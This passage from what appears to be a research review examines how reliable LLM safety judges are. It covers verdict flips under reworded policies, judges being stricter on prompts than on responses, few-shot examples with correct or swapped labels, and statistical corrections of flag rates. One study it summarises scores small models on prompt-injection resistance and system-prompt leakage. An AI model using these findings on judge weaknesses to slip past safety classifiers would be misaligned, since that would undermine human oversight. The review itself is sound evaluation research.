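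The paper's headline figure is that rewording the policy without changing its meaning flips up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond random variation. That figure comes from DeepSeek when the policy's exceptions are moved to the front. Gemini's figure for changed syntax is higher, at 10.4%, but it excludes the many answers Gemini returned in an unreadable format.

In one record that humans labeled safe, an agent republished material from a public-health website. DeepSeek classified this as safe in all three runs with the basic policy and again when the policy was in the passive voice. When the policy used synonyms or put the exceptions first, DeepSeek classified the same act as unsafe because the agent had not checked that it was allowed to use copyrighted content.

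DeepSeek's sensitivity comes almost entirely from the rewrites that move the exceptions, and these are the easiest to dispute as equivalent to the original policy. The paper's example starts with the case in which sharing private information is acceptable. So does its example of a "safe-first" rewrite, which Weng and colleagues class as not equivalent because it may change the default verdict. The two kinds of rewrite differ only slightly, even if all three annotators agreed on which were equivalent. Claude and Gemini also reacted to changed syntax, which is harder to attribute to a change in the policy's meaning.

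When the policy changed from strict to lenient, 515 of the 516 flipped verdicts across the five judges went from unsafe to safe, as they should. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength", which seems too harsh given their own numbers. For DeepSeek, the change in strictness flipped 70.5% of verdicts, while equivalent rewrites flipped about 8.5%, including random variation.

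### Clear cases and a stronger judge

People had labeled 300 of the records under both a strict standard and a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the two labels agree. They report that 18% to 43% of the flips under reworded policies were "unreasonable", meaning that the record was clear and the reworded policy was equivalent to the original.

This range is hard to interpret because it includes random flips and depends on the mix of records and rewrites. Two of the five kinds of rewrite deliberately changed the policy slightly, and the other three were equivalent to the original. For Claude and DeepSeek, two-thirds of the labelled records were clear. If flips were spread evenly, 40% of them (two-thirds of three-fifths) would fall on clear records under equivalent rewrites and so count as unreasonable. The actual shares were 31% for Claude and 43% for DeepSeek.

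The excess over random variation on clear records alone is more informative, ranging from 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini to about 6.5% for Gemini. For three of the four judges, it is within about one percentage point of the excess on ambiguous records. Equivalent rewording therefore has a small effect on clear cases as well as difficult ones.

The change in strictness also flipped the judges' verdicts on 30% to 68% of the clear records, which people had labeled the same way under both standards. Each flip means one of the judge's two verdicts contradicts the human label. The verdicts shifted in the right direction but often changed on records where they should have stayed the same, an error that a test of direction alone would miss.

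The first four judges are small, cheap models. Weng and colleagues later ran the same test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. They found no excess flips under equivalent rewrites, while the change in strictness still flipped 59% of its verdicts. This is good evidence that the problem isn't inherent in language models. By the researchers' definition, 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's flips were still unreasonable, but random variation could account for those.

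A judge's result under one policy may not hold under another. With a second basic policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four small judges to the most sensitive (6.1%), and Claude Haiku's excess fell to 0.5%. A developer whose prompt and response policies differ would have to test the judge with both.

### Why random variation needs its own measurement

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges of quality rather than harm, and also gave the reworded instructions to people. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings. Five language models averaged 0.40 across five wordings of the same instructions. Ten people who rated texts under the same wordings reached 0.80, so some disagreement is normal, but the models' ratings were much less consistent.

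When the models received identical instructions five times at near-zero temperature, agreement was 0.89. At a temperature of 0.7, which makes outputs more random, it fell to 0.39. A researcher who compared wordings at 0.7 without repeating any of them could easily mistake this random variation for an effect of the wording.

Comparing prompts with responses can lead to the same mistake. If a judge's verdicts vary more between identical runs for responses than for prompts, rewording the policy will seem to affect responses more. The repeated runs therefore have to include both prompts and responses.

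### Twelve prompts for one judge

Verdict flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so rewording the policy matters more for a comparison of user prompts and model responses if it pushes most scores the same way. Zhang (2026) found in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* that rewording can have this effect.

Zhang wrote 12 prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts differed in whether they told the judge to assess a response claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they gave it an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings. All 12 prompts defined a harmful response as one with specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour. The judge used them to assess six models' responses to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench.

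The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's prompt, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Most of this came from surface wording, since rates still differed by as much as 20.1 points among prompts of the same type. For example, one prompt without a persona began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and gave a rate of 20.3%, while another began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric" and gave 37.5%.

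Zhang didn't have people check that the prompts were equivalent, so "potential harmfulness" and "contain harmful content" may not mean quite the same thing. Zhang also didn't repeat any prompt to measure random variation, but random variation is unlikely to explain a shift this large. If 7% of verdicts on 400 responses differed between two identical runs, with changes equally likely in either direction, the overall rate would typically move by only one or two percentage points.

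The effect depended on the kind of harm. Across the six models, the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points for copyright, by 5.4 or less for every other category, and by 0 for harassment. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, so it could account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the overall average moved. Copyright may have moved most because the definition fits it badly. Printing a song's lyrics is itself the violation, rather than information that enables one, so the judge has to decide what the definition means in that case.

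The judge flagged no harassment responses under any of the prompts, so the zero variation for harassment isn't evidence that the judge is robust.

Zhang had no human labels and so can't say which of the 12 wordings is most accurate. But a company that used one wording to judge user prompts and another to judge model responses could create a gap of 20 points between equally harmful texts.

### A judge that always gives the same answer

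*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is a mistake to choose the judge whose verdicts change least. A judge that calls every text safe never changes its verdict, so it would pass every test of invariance and show no bias between prompts and responses, even though it does not measure harm.

Chen and colleagues propose two measures. Invariance is the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that shouldn't affect them, and sensitivity is the share that change after an edit that should. A judge that calls everything safe scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after every edit scores the reverse. Chen and colleagues report the measures separately because averaging them would give both of these useless judges 0.5, the same score as a judge that is right half the time on each kind of edit.

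The researchers tested the idea on scientific claims, asking judges whether a sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Some edits changed only the style or word order, while others made the claim stronger, for example by replacing "may improve" with "improves". Three people decided which edits changed the claim. Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers chose a cutoff that kept invariance at 0.90 or above. The seven judges then averaged 0.945 on invariance but only 0.319 on sensitivity. The judges noticed 45% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", and 21% of those that removed a hedge.

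These results show that a very stable judge can be quite insensitive to important changes. But the edits were deliberately small and the cutoff favoured invariance, so judges may not miss two-thirds of important changes in general.

A judge can also fail to respond when its instructions change. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criteria in a set of medical rubrics but kept the answers the same. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, because another small model wrote them. The judges in Weng and colleagues' study followed their policies much better. Guard models may be harder to steer, as Alloula and colleagues found with an unusual definition of safety.

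### What to hold fixed and what to vary

The simplest fair comparison gives the judge the same policy for both roles, with the same definitions, order of exceptions, output format and additional text. Even version numbers and audit notes can change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added such notes to the policy, the four small judges changed 43 verdicts in total, 35 of them from safe to unsafe. The scale should also use the same numbers for both roles, because *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports that judges' scores change when a rubric's levels are renumbered but keep their definitions.

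A company that already uses two policies can apply each one to both user prompts and model responses to separate the effect of the policies from the effect of the texts. The table shows how many texts the judge flags in an invented example where all the texts are at the same harm level.

| | Policy for prompts | Policy for responses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 70% | 55% |
| Responses | 60% | 45% |

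In normal use, the company would see 70% for prompts and 45% for responses. Of that 25-point gap, 15 points come from the policies, and the other 10 would remain under either policy. This comparison only works for rules that make sense for both prompts and responses. A rule against seeking harmful content has no obvious counterpart for responses, so the company would have to test it separately.

The wording of a shared policy might happen to suit prompts better than responses, so the researcher should repeat the comparison with several equivalent wordings and calculate the gap between roles for each. A wording that makes the judge equally stricter towards both roles doesn't change the gap. If the gap varies a lot between wordings, and by more than it varies between repeated runs of the same wording, no single figure describes the judge's role bias.

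The test also has to include edits that really change how harmful the prompts and responses are. A researcher could add a working method to a vague text about poison, or remove one, and have people confirm that the harm level changed. Suppose that when a method is added, the judge raises its score for 80% of the prompts but only 40% of the responses. The judge is then less sensitive to changes in harm in responses, even if its average scores for prompts and responses are equal.

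Changing how strict the policy is provides a second check on sensitivity. Ding and colleagues have suitable data, with 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs that people checked and graded in five tiers. Half of the texts count as harmful under their strict standard, and a quarter do under their loose one. Because the share of harmful texts changes with the standard, recall and the false-positive rate are better measures here than F1.

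Detecting small effects of wording takes fairly large samples. Weng and colleagues calculate that, with random variation of 5%, it takes about 185 texts to detect 5 points of excess flips and 477 to detect 3. Those numbers are for one group of texts, and showing that a rewrite affects responses more than prompts would take more texts in each role. The decisive test of role, which presents the same content as a prompt and as a response, could include these rewrites. This would require more runs of the judge but no more texts.

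## Why examples in the judge's prompt do not remove the bias

Developers can add a few labelled examples to the judge's prompt instead of rewriting the safety policy. When Hu and colleagues tried this with two examples, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were still far worse at judging responses than prompts, even when the examples were responses.

Examples in the judge's prompt may fail to remove the bias for at least four reasons. They may make the judge stricter or more lenient with every text, which leaves the gap between prompts and responses unchanged. The judge may be too strict with some texts and too lenient with others, which no overall change in strictness can fix. Two examples may contain too little information about where one harm level ends and the next begins. Or the judge may keep to a boundary between safe and harmful that it learned in training, whatever the examples show. All four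 could apply at once, but they call for different remedies. More examples should help if two contain too little information, but not if the judge keeps to its learned boundary.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a judge's chance of flagging a text follows one logistic curve for prompts and another for responses. Both curves have slope a, and the flagging thresholds are b_P for prompts and b_R for responses. At any harm level θ, the difference between the log odds of a flag for a prompt and for a response is

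a(θ − b_P) − a(θ − b_R) = a(b_R − b_P)

If examples lower both thresholds by the same amount d, both log odds rise by ad, so their difference is still a(b_R − b_P).

One of the invented judges from the worked examples on item bias has a threshold 0.45 levels higher for responses than for prompts. The table shows what happens if examples in the judge's prompt lower both thresholds by 0.45 levels.

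| True harm level | Prompts flagged, before | Responses flagged, before | Prompts flagged, after | Responses flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2% | 9% | 4% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 36% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 77% | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 95% | 90% |

The judge is now stricter with both prompts and responses, but at every harm level the odds of a flag are still 2.25 times as high for a prompt as for an equally harmful response. A developer who tested the judge only on responses would think the bias was gone, because it now flags them at the rates it used to apply to prompts. The difference in flag rates can also hide the bias. At level 3 it shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5, but only because both rates are getting close to 100%. At level 1 it grows from 10 points to 16.

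This shows how examples could fail, but Microsoft's data don't fit it well. Hu and colleagues' appendix gives enough detail to estimate how many safe texts each judge flagged with each set of examples. When the examples were responses, DeepSeek flagged many more safe responses but slightly fewer safe prompts, down from about 220 to about 210. GPT-5's false alarms also changed more on responses than on prompts. The set of examples that made it strictest raised them by about 25% on responses and 8% on prompts.

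A shift that mainly affects responses would work for the judge in the table, but it can't work for a judge whose curve is flatter for responses than for prompts. One such judge flagged 43%, 60% and 75% of responses at levels 1 to 3, compared with 20%, 60% and 90% of prompts. If a developer raises the threshold for responses until the judge flags 20% at level 1, as it does for prompts, it flags only 33% at level 2 and 50% at level 3. If the developer instead lowers the threshold until the judge flags 90% at level 3, it flags 69% at level 1.

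GPT-5 is in a similar position, because it distinguishes harmful texts from safe ones less well among responses (a d-prime of 1.6) than among prompts (3.1). Under the signal-detection model, it would have to flag about 41% of safe responses to catch 92% of harmful ones, the rate it achieved with prompts. In Microsoft's data, that would mean roughly 2,000 false alarms instead of 233.

### Opposite errors

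GPT-5 both missed harmful responses and flagged safe ones, so making it stricter reduces misses but adds false alarms. With the set of examples that made it strictest, it caught about a dozen more harmful texts but also flagged almost 60 more safe ones. This change is worthwhile only for an operator who considers a miss about five times as bad as a false alarm.

With one set of prompt examples, GPT-5 made about 55 fewer false alarms on responses and about ten fewer misses. Changing the threshold alone can't reduce both kinds of error, so examples may sometimes help a judge tell harmful responses from safe ones. But this was the best of six sets, so some of the improvement is probably luck, and GPT-5 still missed about 45% of the harmful responses.

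In principle, examples can teach a distinction as well as a threshold. A developer could pair the answer about how a thumbscrew breaks fingers, labelled as medium violence, with an answer about the same device that leaves out the injuries, labelled safe. The pair would show the judge that the label depends on the description of injuries rather than the educational tone. Hu and colleagues describe their sets of examples as sampled, so they probably didn't choose them to correct particular errors.

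A judge might not learn the intended lesson from examples, though. In Yue and Vance's study of online comments, eight labelled examples made Claude Haiku's false trend worse.

### How much two examples can show

Each of the four categories on Microsoft's scale has three boundaries (safe to low, low to medium, and medium to high), for a total of 12. One safe text and one unsafe text can't show where all 12 are.

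A simple model gives an idea of how many examples would be enough. Suppose the texts at each level are spread evenly across it, and the judge sees n correctly labelled texts from each level. On average, the closest example below a boundary is 1/(n + 1) of a level away from it, and so is the closest example above it. The boundary could be anywhere between those two examples, so

average range of uncertainty = 2 / (n + 1) levels

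With one example per level, the judge can place the boundary only to within a full level, compared with a fifth of a level with nine examples. Nine examples for each of four levels in four categories would be 144 texts, or 288 if prompts and responses needed separate sets.

This is a rough estimate. A judge learning the scale from examples alone would need more of them, because real texts differ in much more than harm, while a judge that already understands the written definitions would need fewer. A developer can also use far fewer examples by choosing pairs of texts from just either side of a boundary.

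Still, a shortage of examples can't be the main reason that responses are harder to judge, because GPT-5 judged prompts well without any examples. It may not explain why adding examples had so little effect either, since a judge could have enough information in its prompt and not use it. Giving the judge examples with the wrong labels could test this, because a judge that relies on its examples should then get worse.

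### Examples with the wrong labels

Alloula and colleagues ran this test on 13 judges, ten general-purpose models and three guard models. They gave the judges two to four examples, first with the correct labels and then with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped.

The researchers used three datasets. MultilingualPrompts has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and its safe requests closely resemble unsafe ones. NovelPrompts has 194 English requests that mention slang or events from after July 2025, the training cutoff of many of the judges. SORRY-Bench is a public collection from which the researchers took 1,000 texts. For these, the judge decides whether a response complies with an unsafe request. The table shows the average F1.

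| Dataset | Texts judged | No examples | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultilingualPrompts | Prompts | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| NovelPrompts | Prompts | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| SORRY-Bench | Responses | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

On the two sets of prompts, wrongly labelled examples worked almost as well as correctly labelled ones and very slightly better than none. The judges evidently made little use of the labels, so a few more examples of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

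Alloula and colleagues compare their findings with a similar earlier result on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) found that wrong labels in the examples only slightly reduced the performance of older models. Examples helped those models much more than they helped the 13 judges, perhaps because a modern judge already gets the possible labels and the answer format from its instructions.

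When the judges rated responses in SORRY-Bench, even correct examples lowered their average F1, and swapped labels lowered it much further. The researchers attribute the larger drop to a few of the weakest judges, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and the small model Tiny Aya. These judges followed the swapped labels, which lowered their scores. In general, the judges that changed more verdicts after seeing correct examples or useful information also changed more after seeing misleading examples or information. A developer who picks a judge because it learns readily from examples therefore needs to label them especially carefully.

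SORRY-Bench differs from the other two datasets in how it defines harm as well as in the role of its texts, so the drop there doesn't show that examples are generally worse for judging responses.

### The boundary a judge learned in training

Alloula and colleagues think that a judge ignores correct labels because it keeps to the boundary between safe and unsafe that it learned in training. To test this, they looked separately at how well a judge understands a text and how well it applies a policy to it.

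To test the judges' understanding, the researchers added a short explanation of the unfamiliar term in each request. One note explained that "Bombakhalas" describes something crazy that is about to finish. On NovelPrompts, these notes raised the average F1 by 0.06, and the F1 of Cohere's Command A by 0.19. Notes from other requests had little effect. On MultilingualPrompts, even the right notes gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges already knew the regional terms. Judges can therefore use information in the prompt when it fills a gap in their knowledge. The judges also changed their verdicts more often on texts with rarer words.

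The judges responded much less to changes in the policy. Leaving out the definition of safety changed average accuracy by no more than 0.02, which suggests that the definition mostly matched what the judges had already learned. The researchers also tried two altered definitions. One made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of a harm category unsafe, so that even a request for self-harm resources counted as unsafe. On MultilingualPrompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5%.

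The judges could generally apply a new definition of "unsafe", so this wasn't a general failure to follow instructions. When the researchers defined it as any mention of a ball sport, most judges were right more than 95% of the time on texts about sports and other harmless topics. Llama Guard 4 and a guard model from NVIDIA did much worse. The Claude models instead misjudged 15% to 35% of the requests in MultilingualPrompts, all of which were safe under the ball-sport rule.

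The researchers also replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with neutral labels, such as "Category 1" and "Category 2", and removed every mention of safety. When given the altered definitions, the judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had with the safety wording. This is good evidence that mentioning safety makes judges less likely to follow a new policy, although the neutral instructions also state each rule more directly, and that may explain some of the effect.

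More changes don't always mean better judgments. The next table gives each judge's balanced accuracy on MultilingualPrompts. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on harmful texts and its accuracy on safe ones, so guessing would score 50%.

| Definition of unsafe | Texts judged | "Safe" and "unsafe" | Neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Prompts | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Original | Responses | 72.6% | 70.8% |
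| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | Prompts | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | Responses | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Any mention unsafe | Prompts | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Any mention unsafe | Responses | 68.4% | 49.4% |

Neutral labels removed the whole loss in one case, made almost no difference in two others, and lowered the judges' accuracy on responses to chance under the strictest definition. In the other two datasets, they raised accuracy on responses by 2 to 7 points under the altered definitions. A developer could reasonably try them, but would have to test them on prompts and responses separately.

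In the top rows of the table, the judges were more accurate on responses than on prompts, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found. On NovelPrompts, the two were nearly equal (65.7% and 66.4%). In these tests the judges saw the prompt along with the response, and the researchers had deliberately made the prompts difficult. Even so, it seems judges don't always do worse on responses. The direction of the gap can depend on the texts and on what the judge sees.

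Instructions can still move the boundary. The judges in Weng and colleagues' experiment responded strongly to a change from a strict policy to a lenient one. Those policies stated exactly when an act such as sharing data became unsafe, which may be easier to follow than a new definition of a whole category. The judges in Alloula and colleagues' study also differed from one another. GPT-5.2 was among the most responsive to new definitions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least.

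A boundary set in training would explain why examples do so little, but not why GPT-5 is less accurate on responses than on user prompts. Perhaps safety training gives a model more practice at deciding which requests to refuse than at grading finished answers, but none of these studies tests that. The guard in HaloGuard 2.0 judged responses better after more training on them, which shows that training can move a boundary even though prompting often doesn't.

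### A trial in which examples helped

In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) found larger benefits from examples. Dussert tested whether small language models can monitor a chatbot's compliance with European rules on AI and privacy. Four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters read prompts with their responses and answered four true-or-false questions about each response, covering one of five criteria, such as transparency or resistance to prompt injection. Dussert then added five labelled examples per criterion to the models' instructions.

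| Judge | Agreement with Dussert's labels, no examples (49 cases) | Change with examples (44 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8% | +11.8 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 71.9% | +8.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | +5.1 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.3% | −0.2 points |

Qwen's agreement rose by 43.7 points on prompt injection and fell by 30 points on human oversight, which is about whether a response leaves important decisions to people. A developer who checked only the average would conclude that the examples had no effect.

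The gains are encouraging but very uncertain. Dussert puts the margin of error for one criterion at 15 to 30 points, depending on whether the four answers about a case count as independent. The more cautious method still gives a margin of about 14 points for a rate based on all 44 cases, although comparing a judge with itself on the same cases is more precise. Dussert also wrote the questions and labelled the cases alone. If the 25 examples came from the same 49 cases, at least 20 must also have been among the 44 used to test the judges, which would inflate the gains.

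The examples may also have helped mostly by clarifying an odd answer format. "True" always means that the response complies with the rules, but 11 of the 20 questions ask about a violation. If a response reveals the system's instructions, the right answer to "Does the response reveal parts of the system prompt?" is "false". A judge that took such questions literally would get them wrong, and a few examples would correct the mistake. That would fit Qwen's results on prompt injection, where three of the four questions ask about a violation and its agreement without examples was 41.7%, worse than guessing. Dussert offers another explanation, that the models confuse describing an injection attempt with obeying it.

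If the answer format accounts for much of the gain, a safety judge that already gives grades in the right form gains less from examples. The trial is still a good reason not to dismiss examples, particularly for small models. It can't show whether they close a gap between user prompts and model responses, because all its questions were about responses.

### More examples, or better-matched ones

None of these studies used enough examples to rule out that a large number would help. Hu and colleagues used two, Alloula and colleagues at most four, and Dussert five per criterion. A hundred well-chosen examples might still remove the bias, especially if they came in pairs that differ only in the detail that makes one text harmful.

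Only Hu and colleagues have tested examples that match the role of the judged text, and their trial used three pairs of responses, too few to settle whether such examples work.

A larger experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would vary the number of examples, their role and whether their labels are correct, then measure recall and the false-positive rate for prompts and responses at each harm level. If judges lack information, accuracy should rise steadily as correctly labeled examples are added and fall as examples with swapped labels are added. If judges keep to a boundary learned in training, neither kind of example should change accuracy much. If examples only move a threshold, recall and the false-positive rate should rise or fall together. The experiment would need several sets of examples of each size, and repeated runs of each set, to separate these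 patterns from chance.

Cost may limit how developers can use a positive result. The responses in Microsoft's study average 311 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while the prompts average 24. Adding 144 prompts to the judge's instructions would therefore add about 3,400 tokens, but adding 144 responses would add about 45,000, and the judge would have to process them for every text it assessed. At that length, training the judge on the same examples or correcting its scores afterwards could be cheaper.

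## Correcting the scores after judging

A developer can also leave the judge and its instructions unchanged and correct its output afterwards. Most such corrections start with a sample of texts that both people and the judge have labelled, which shows how often the judge errs and in which direction.

### Estimating the true rate of harm

The simplest correction applies to the share of texts that a judge flags. Some flags are right and others are false alarms, so

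flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges.

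In Microsoft's study, GPT-5 flagged 303 of the 5,000 response decisions (6.1%), while people labelled 146 of them harmful (2.9%). With GPT-5's recall and false-positive rate on responses, the formula gives

(0.0606 − 0.0480) / (0.479 − 0.0480) = 0.029

This has to come out right, because the error rates come from the same 5,000 decisions. In practice, a developer would measure the error rates on one set of texts and apply them to another set that nobody has labelled. Suppose the developer had human labels only for prompts, on which GPT-5 has a recall of 0.917 and a false-positive rate of 4.1%:

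(0.0606 − 0.0415) / (0.917 − 0.0415) = 0.022

The corrected estimate for responses is 2.2%, about a quarter below the human-labeled rate of 2.9%. This error would distort a claim about how much the models reduce harm. According to the human labels, the rate falls nearly sixfold, from 17.1% of decisions on prompts to 2.9% on responses. GPT-5's raw flags show only a threefold drop, from 19.1% to 6.1%. After both rates are corrected with the prompt error rates, the drop is nearly eightfold.

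The 2.2% estimate is this close partly by luck. On its own, GPT-5's low recall on responses would have lowered the estimate to 1.5%, but its slightly higher false-positive rate raised it again. The errors are much larger within single categories. Hu and colleagues' paper does not include the figures in this table or the other calculations from Microsoft's data below, but they follow from the counts in its appendices.

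| Category | Responses GPT-5 flagged | Responses people labelled harmful | Corrected with prompt error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 5.4% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Sexual | 3.8% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| Violence | 11.1% | 2.6% | −0.4% |
| Self-harm | 4.0% | 1.4% | 3.7% |

A negative rate of harm is impossible, so a developer who gets one can tell that the error rates don't fit, but nothing about the 0.5% estimate for hate reveals the problem. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the overall corrected estimate is −3.6%. Its raw flag rate on responses, 2.4%, was nearly right because its misses and false alarms almost cancelled out, so the correction makes the estimate much less accurate.

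Lee and colleagues note that the formula allows the share of harmful texts to differ between the labelled set and the new one, but requires the judge's recall and false-positive rate to be the same in both. A developer can therefore measure these rates on a labelled set that is half harmful and use them to correct scores for live traffic that is almost entirely safe. But the assumption of equal rates fails between prompts and responses, and it could also fail between two sets of responses. If a new chatbot's harmful answers were more severe, GPT-5 would catch more of them and the old recall would be too low. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, then combining the corrected results.

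The formula also extends to graded scores if the two error rates are replaced with a table of how often the judge gives each level to texts that are really at each level. For Microsoft's responses, all of the table's entries for high-level harm would depend on seven decisions.

Using a judge's error rates on prompts to correct its scores for responses could also lead a company to approve an unsafe chatbot. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit by converting that limit into the share of responses the judge may flag. If a company accepts harm in 5% of response decisions, GPT-5's error rates on responses convert this to a limit of 7.0% flagged. Its error rates on prompts give a limit of 8.5%, and a chatbot could meet that limit even with harm in 8.6% of response decisions. Feng and colleagues also tighten the limit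 to allow for chance errors in the estimated rates. But this margin covers only the uncertainty from a small sample, so measuring the error rates on more prompts would make the company more confident in the wrong limit.

### When a correction reverses the result

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies when such corrections can be trusted. Its main diagnostic is J, the judge's recall minus its false-positive rate. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags harmful and safe texts equally often has a J of 0. The correction formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. At a J of 0.1, overstating the flagged rate by one percentage point raises the corrected estimate by ten points.

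When a researcher compares two groups using one set of error rates, the difference in J between the groups also matters. Fiedler calls this difference ΔJ and studied it in simulations where one model was truly 5 points more accurate than another. J was 0.3 for the first model, and Fiedler raised it for the second until ΔJ reached 0.3. By then, the shared correction had a larger bias than the raw verdicts, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference in accuracy less often.

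The errors were larger in a test on real answers. Fiedler had two language models judge the reasoning of two smaller ones, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, estimated from the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
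| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Formula, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful.

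The maths result is in some ways more worrying because the diagnostics looked acceptable. The interval for ΔJ included zero, yet the shared correction produced a clear difference between two models that were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats J and ΔJ as warning signs, and a good value of either doesn't prove that a correction is safe.

By these measures, prompts and responses differ too much to correct together. GPT-5's J is 0.88 on Microsoft's prompts and 0.43 on the responses. The difference of −0.44 (roughly −0.53 to −0.36) is larger than the −0.29 in the biology example. This is partly because the harmful responses are milder, so ΔJ doesn't measure a judge's bias towards a role. Whatever the cause, the error rates from prompts are wrong for correcting response scores.

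### How many labels a correction needs

A judge's scores can be corrected by having people label some responses and measuring the judge's errors on them. Those labels could also be used to count harmful responses directly, without the judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives a ratio that compares the two options. The ratio is the number of human labels needed for a direct count divided by the number needed to calibrate a judge to the same precision, assuming that the judge can label an unlimited number of further texts.

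For GPT-5, the ratio is about 2.4 on Microsoft's prompts and 0.11 on the responses. Calibrating GPT-5 would take less than half as many human labels as counting harmful prompts directly, but about nine times as many as counting harmful responses directly. The rarity of harmful responses explains only part of the difference, since the ratio for responses would still be 0.38 if harmful responses were as common as harmful prompts.

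These figures favour the judge, because they assume the developer can choose the best mix of harmful and safe texts to label. To find enough harmful responses, people would first have to read many safe ones, and the ratio doesn't include that work.

Results for other judges aren't much better. Choi, Kuai and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers to exam questions, and calibration saved labels for 6 of the 56 pairings on a text benchmark and for none on a benchmark with images. Even an accurate judge didn't guarantee savings. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but its ratio was 0.25. Accuracy can be high in such cases because a strong model's answers are mostly correct, so a judge that accepts nearly all of them is usually right.

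PPI++, the last method in Fiedler's table, makes better use of the same labels. It starts with the share of harmful texts in a human-labelled sample, then adds the judge's flag rate on the full set minus its flag rate on the sample, multiplied by a weight. The weight shrinks as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge the estimate is just the share from the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the older formula.

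For GPT-5, the best weight would be about 0.80 on prompts and 0.21 on responses. Using these weights could save up to 70% of the human labels on prompts but only about 9% on responses. PPI++ also needs labelled texts of the same kind as those it is estimating, with the same share of harmful texts. Lee and colleagues show that the basic version of the method becomes biased when that share changes, while the older formula doesn't. A company whose traffic changes from month to month would have to keep labelling new samples.

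### Multicalibration

Multicalibration adjusts the score of each text, whereas the corrections described so far adjust only an estimated rate. A judge that gives probabilities is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are harmful. It can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for prompts and for responses. Suppose it scores equal numbers of prompts and responses at 0.5, and 70% of those prompts but only 30% of those responses are harmful. The errors cancel because half of the texts are harmful overall. Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once, at every score.

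*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea to judges that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Its method, CallM, takes the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of the two answers' text as input. It learns where the judge is too confident or not confident enough from comparisons that people have already decided, then adjusts the judge's confidence in new comparisons.

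The paper proves a limit on the error that remains in any group, such as comparisons where the first answer is much longer. The limit is low if the text summary captures either the judge's errors or who belongs to the group, so the developer needn't know about a bias in advance. If the summary captures neither, a bias can survive. Telling CallM which comparisons belong to the group removes this gap, and the limit becomes

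remaining bias ≤ permitted calibration error / share of comparisons in the group and confidence band

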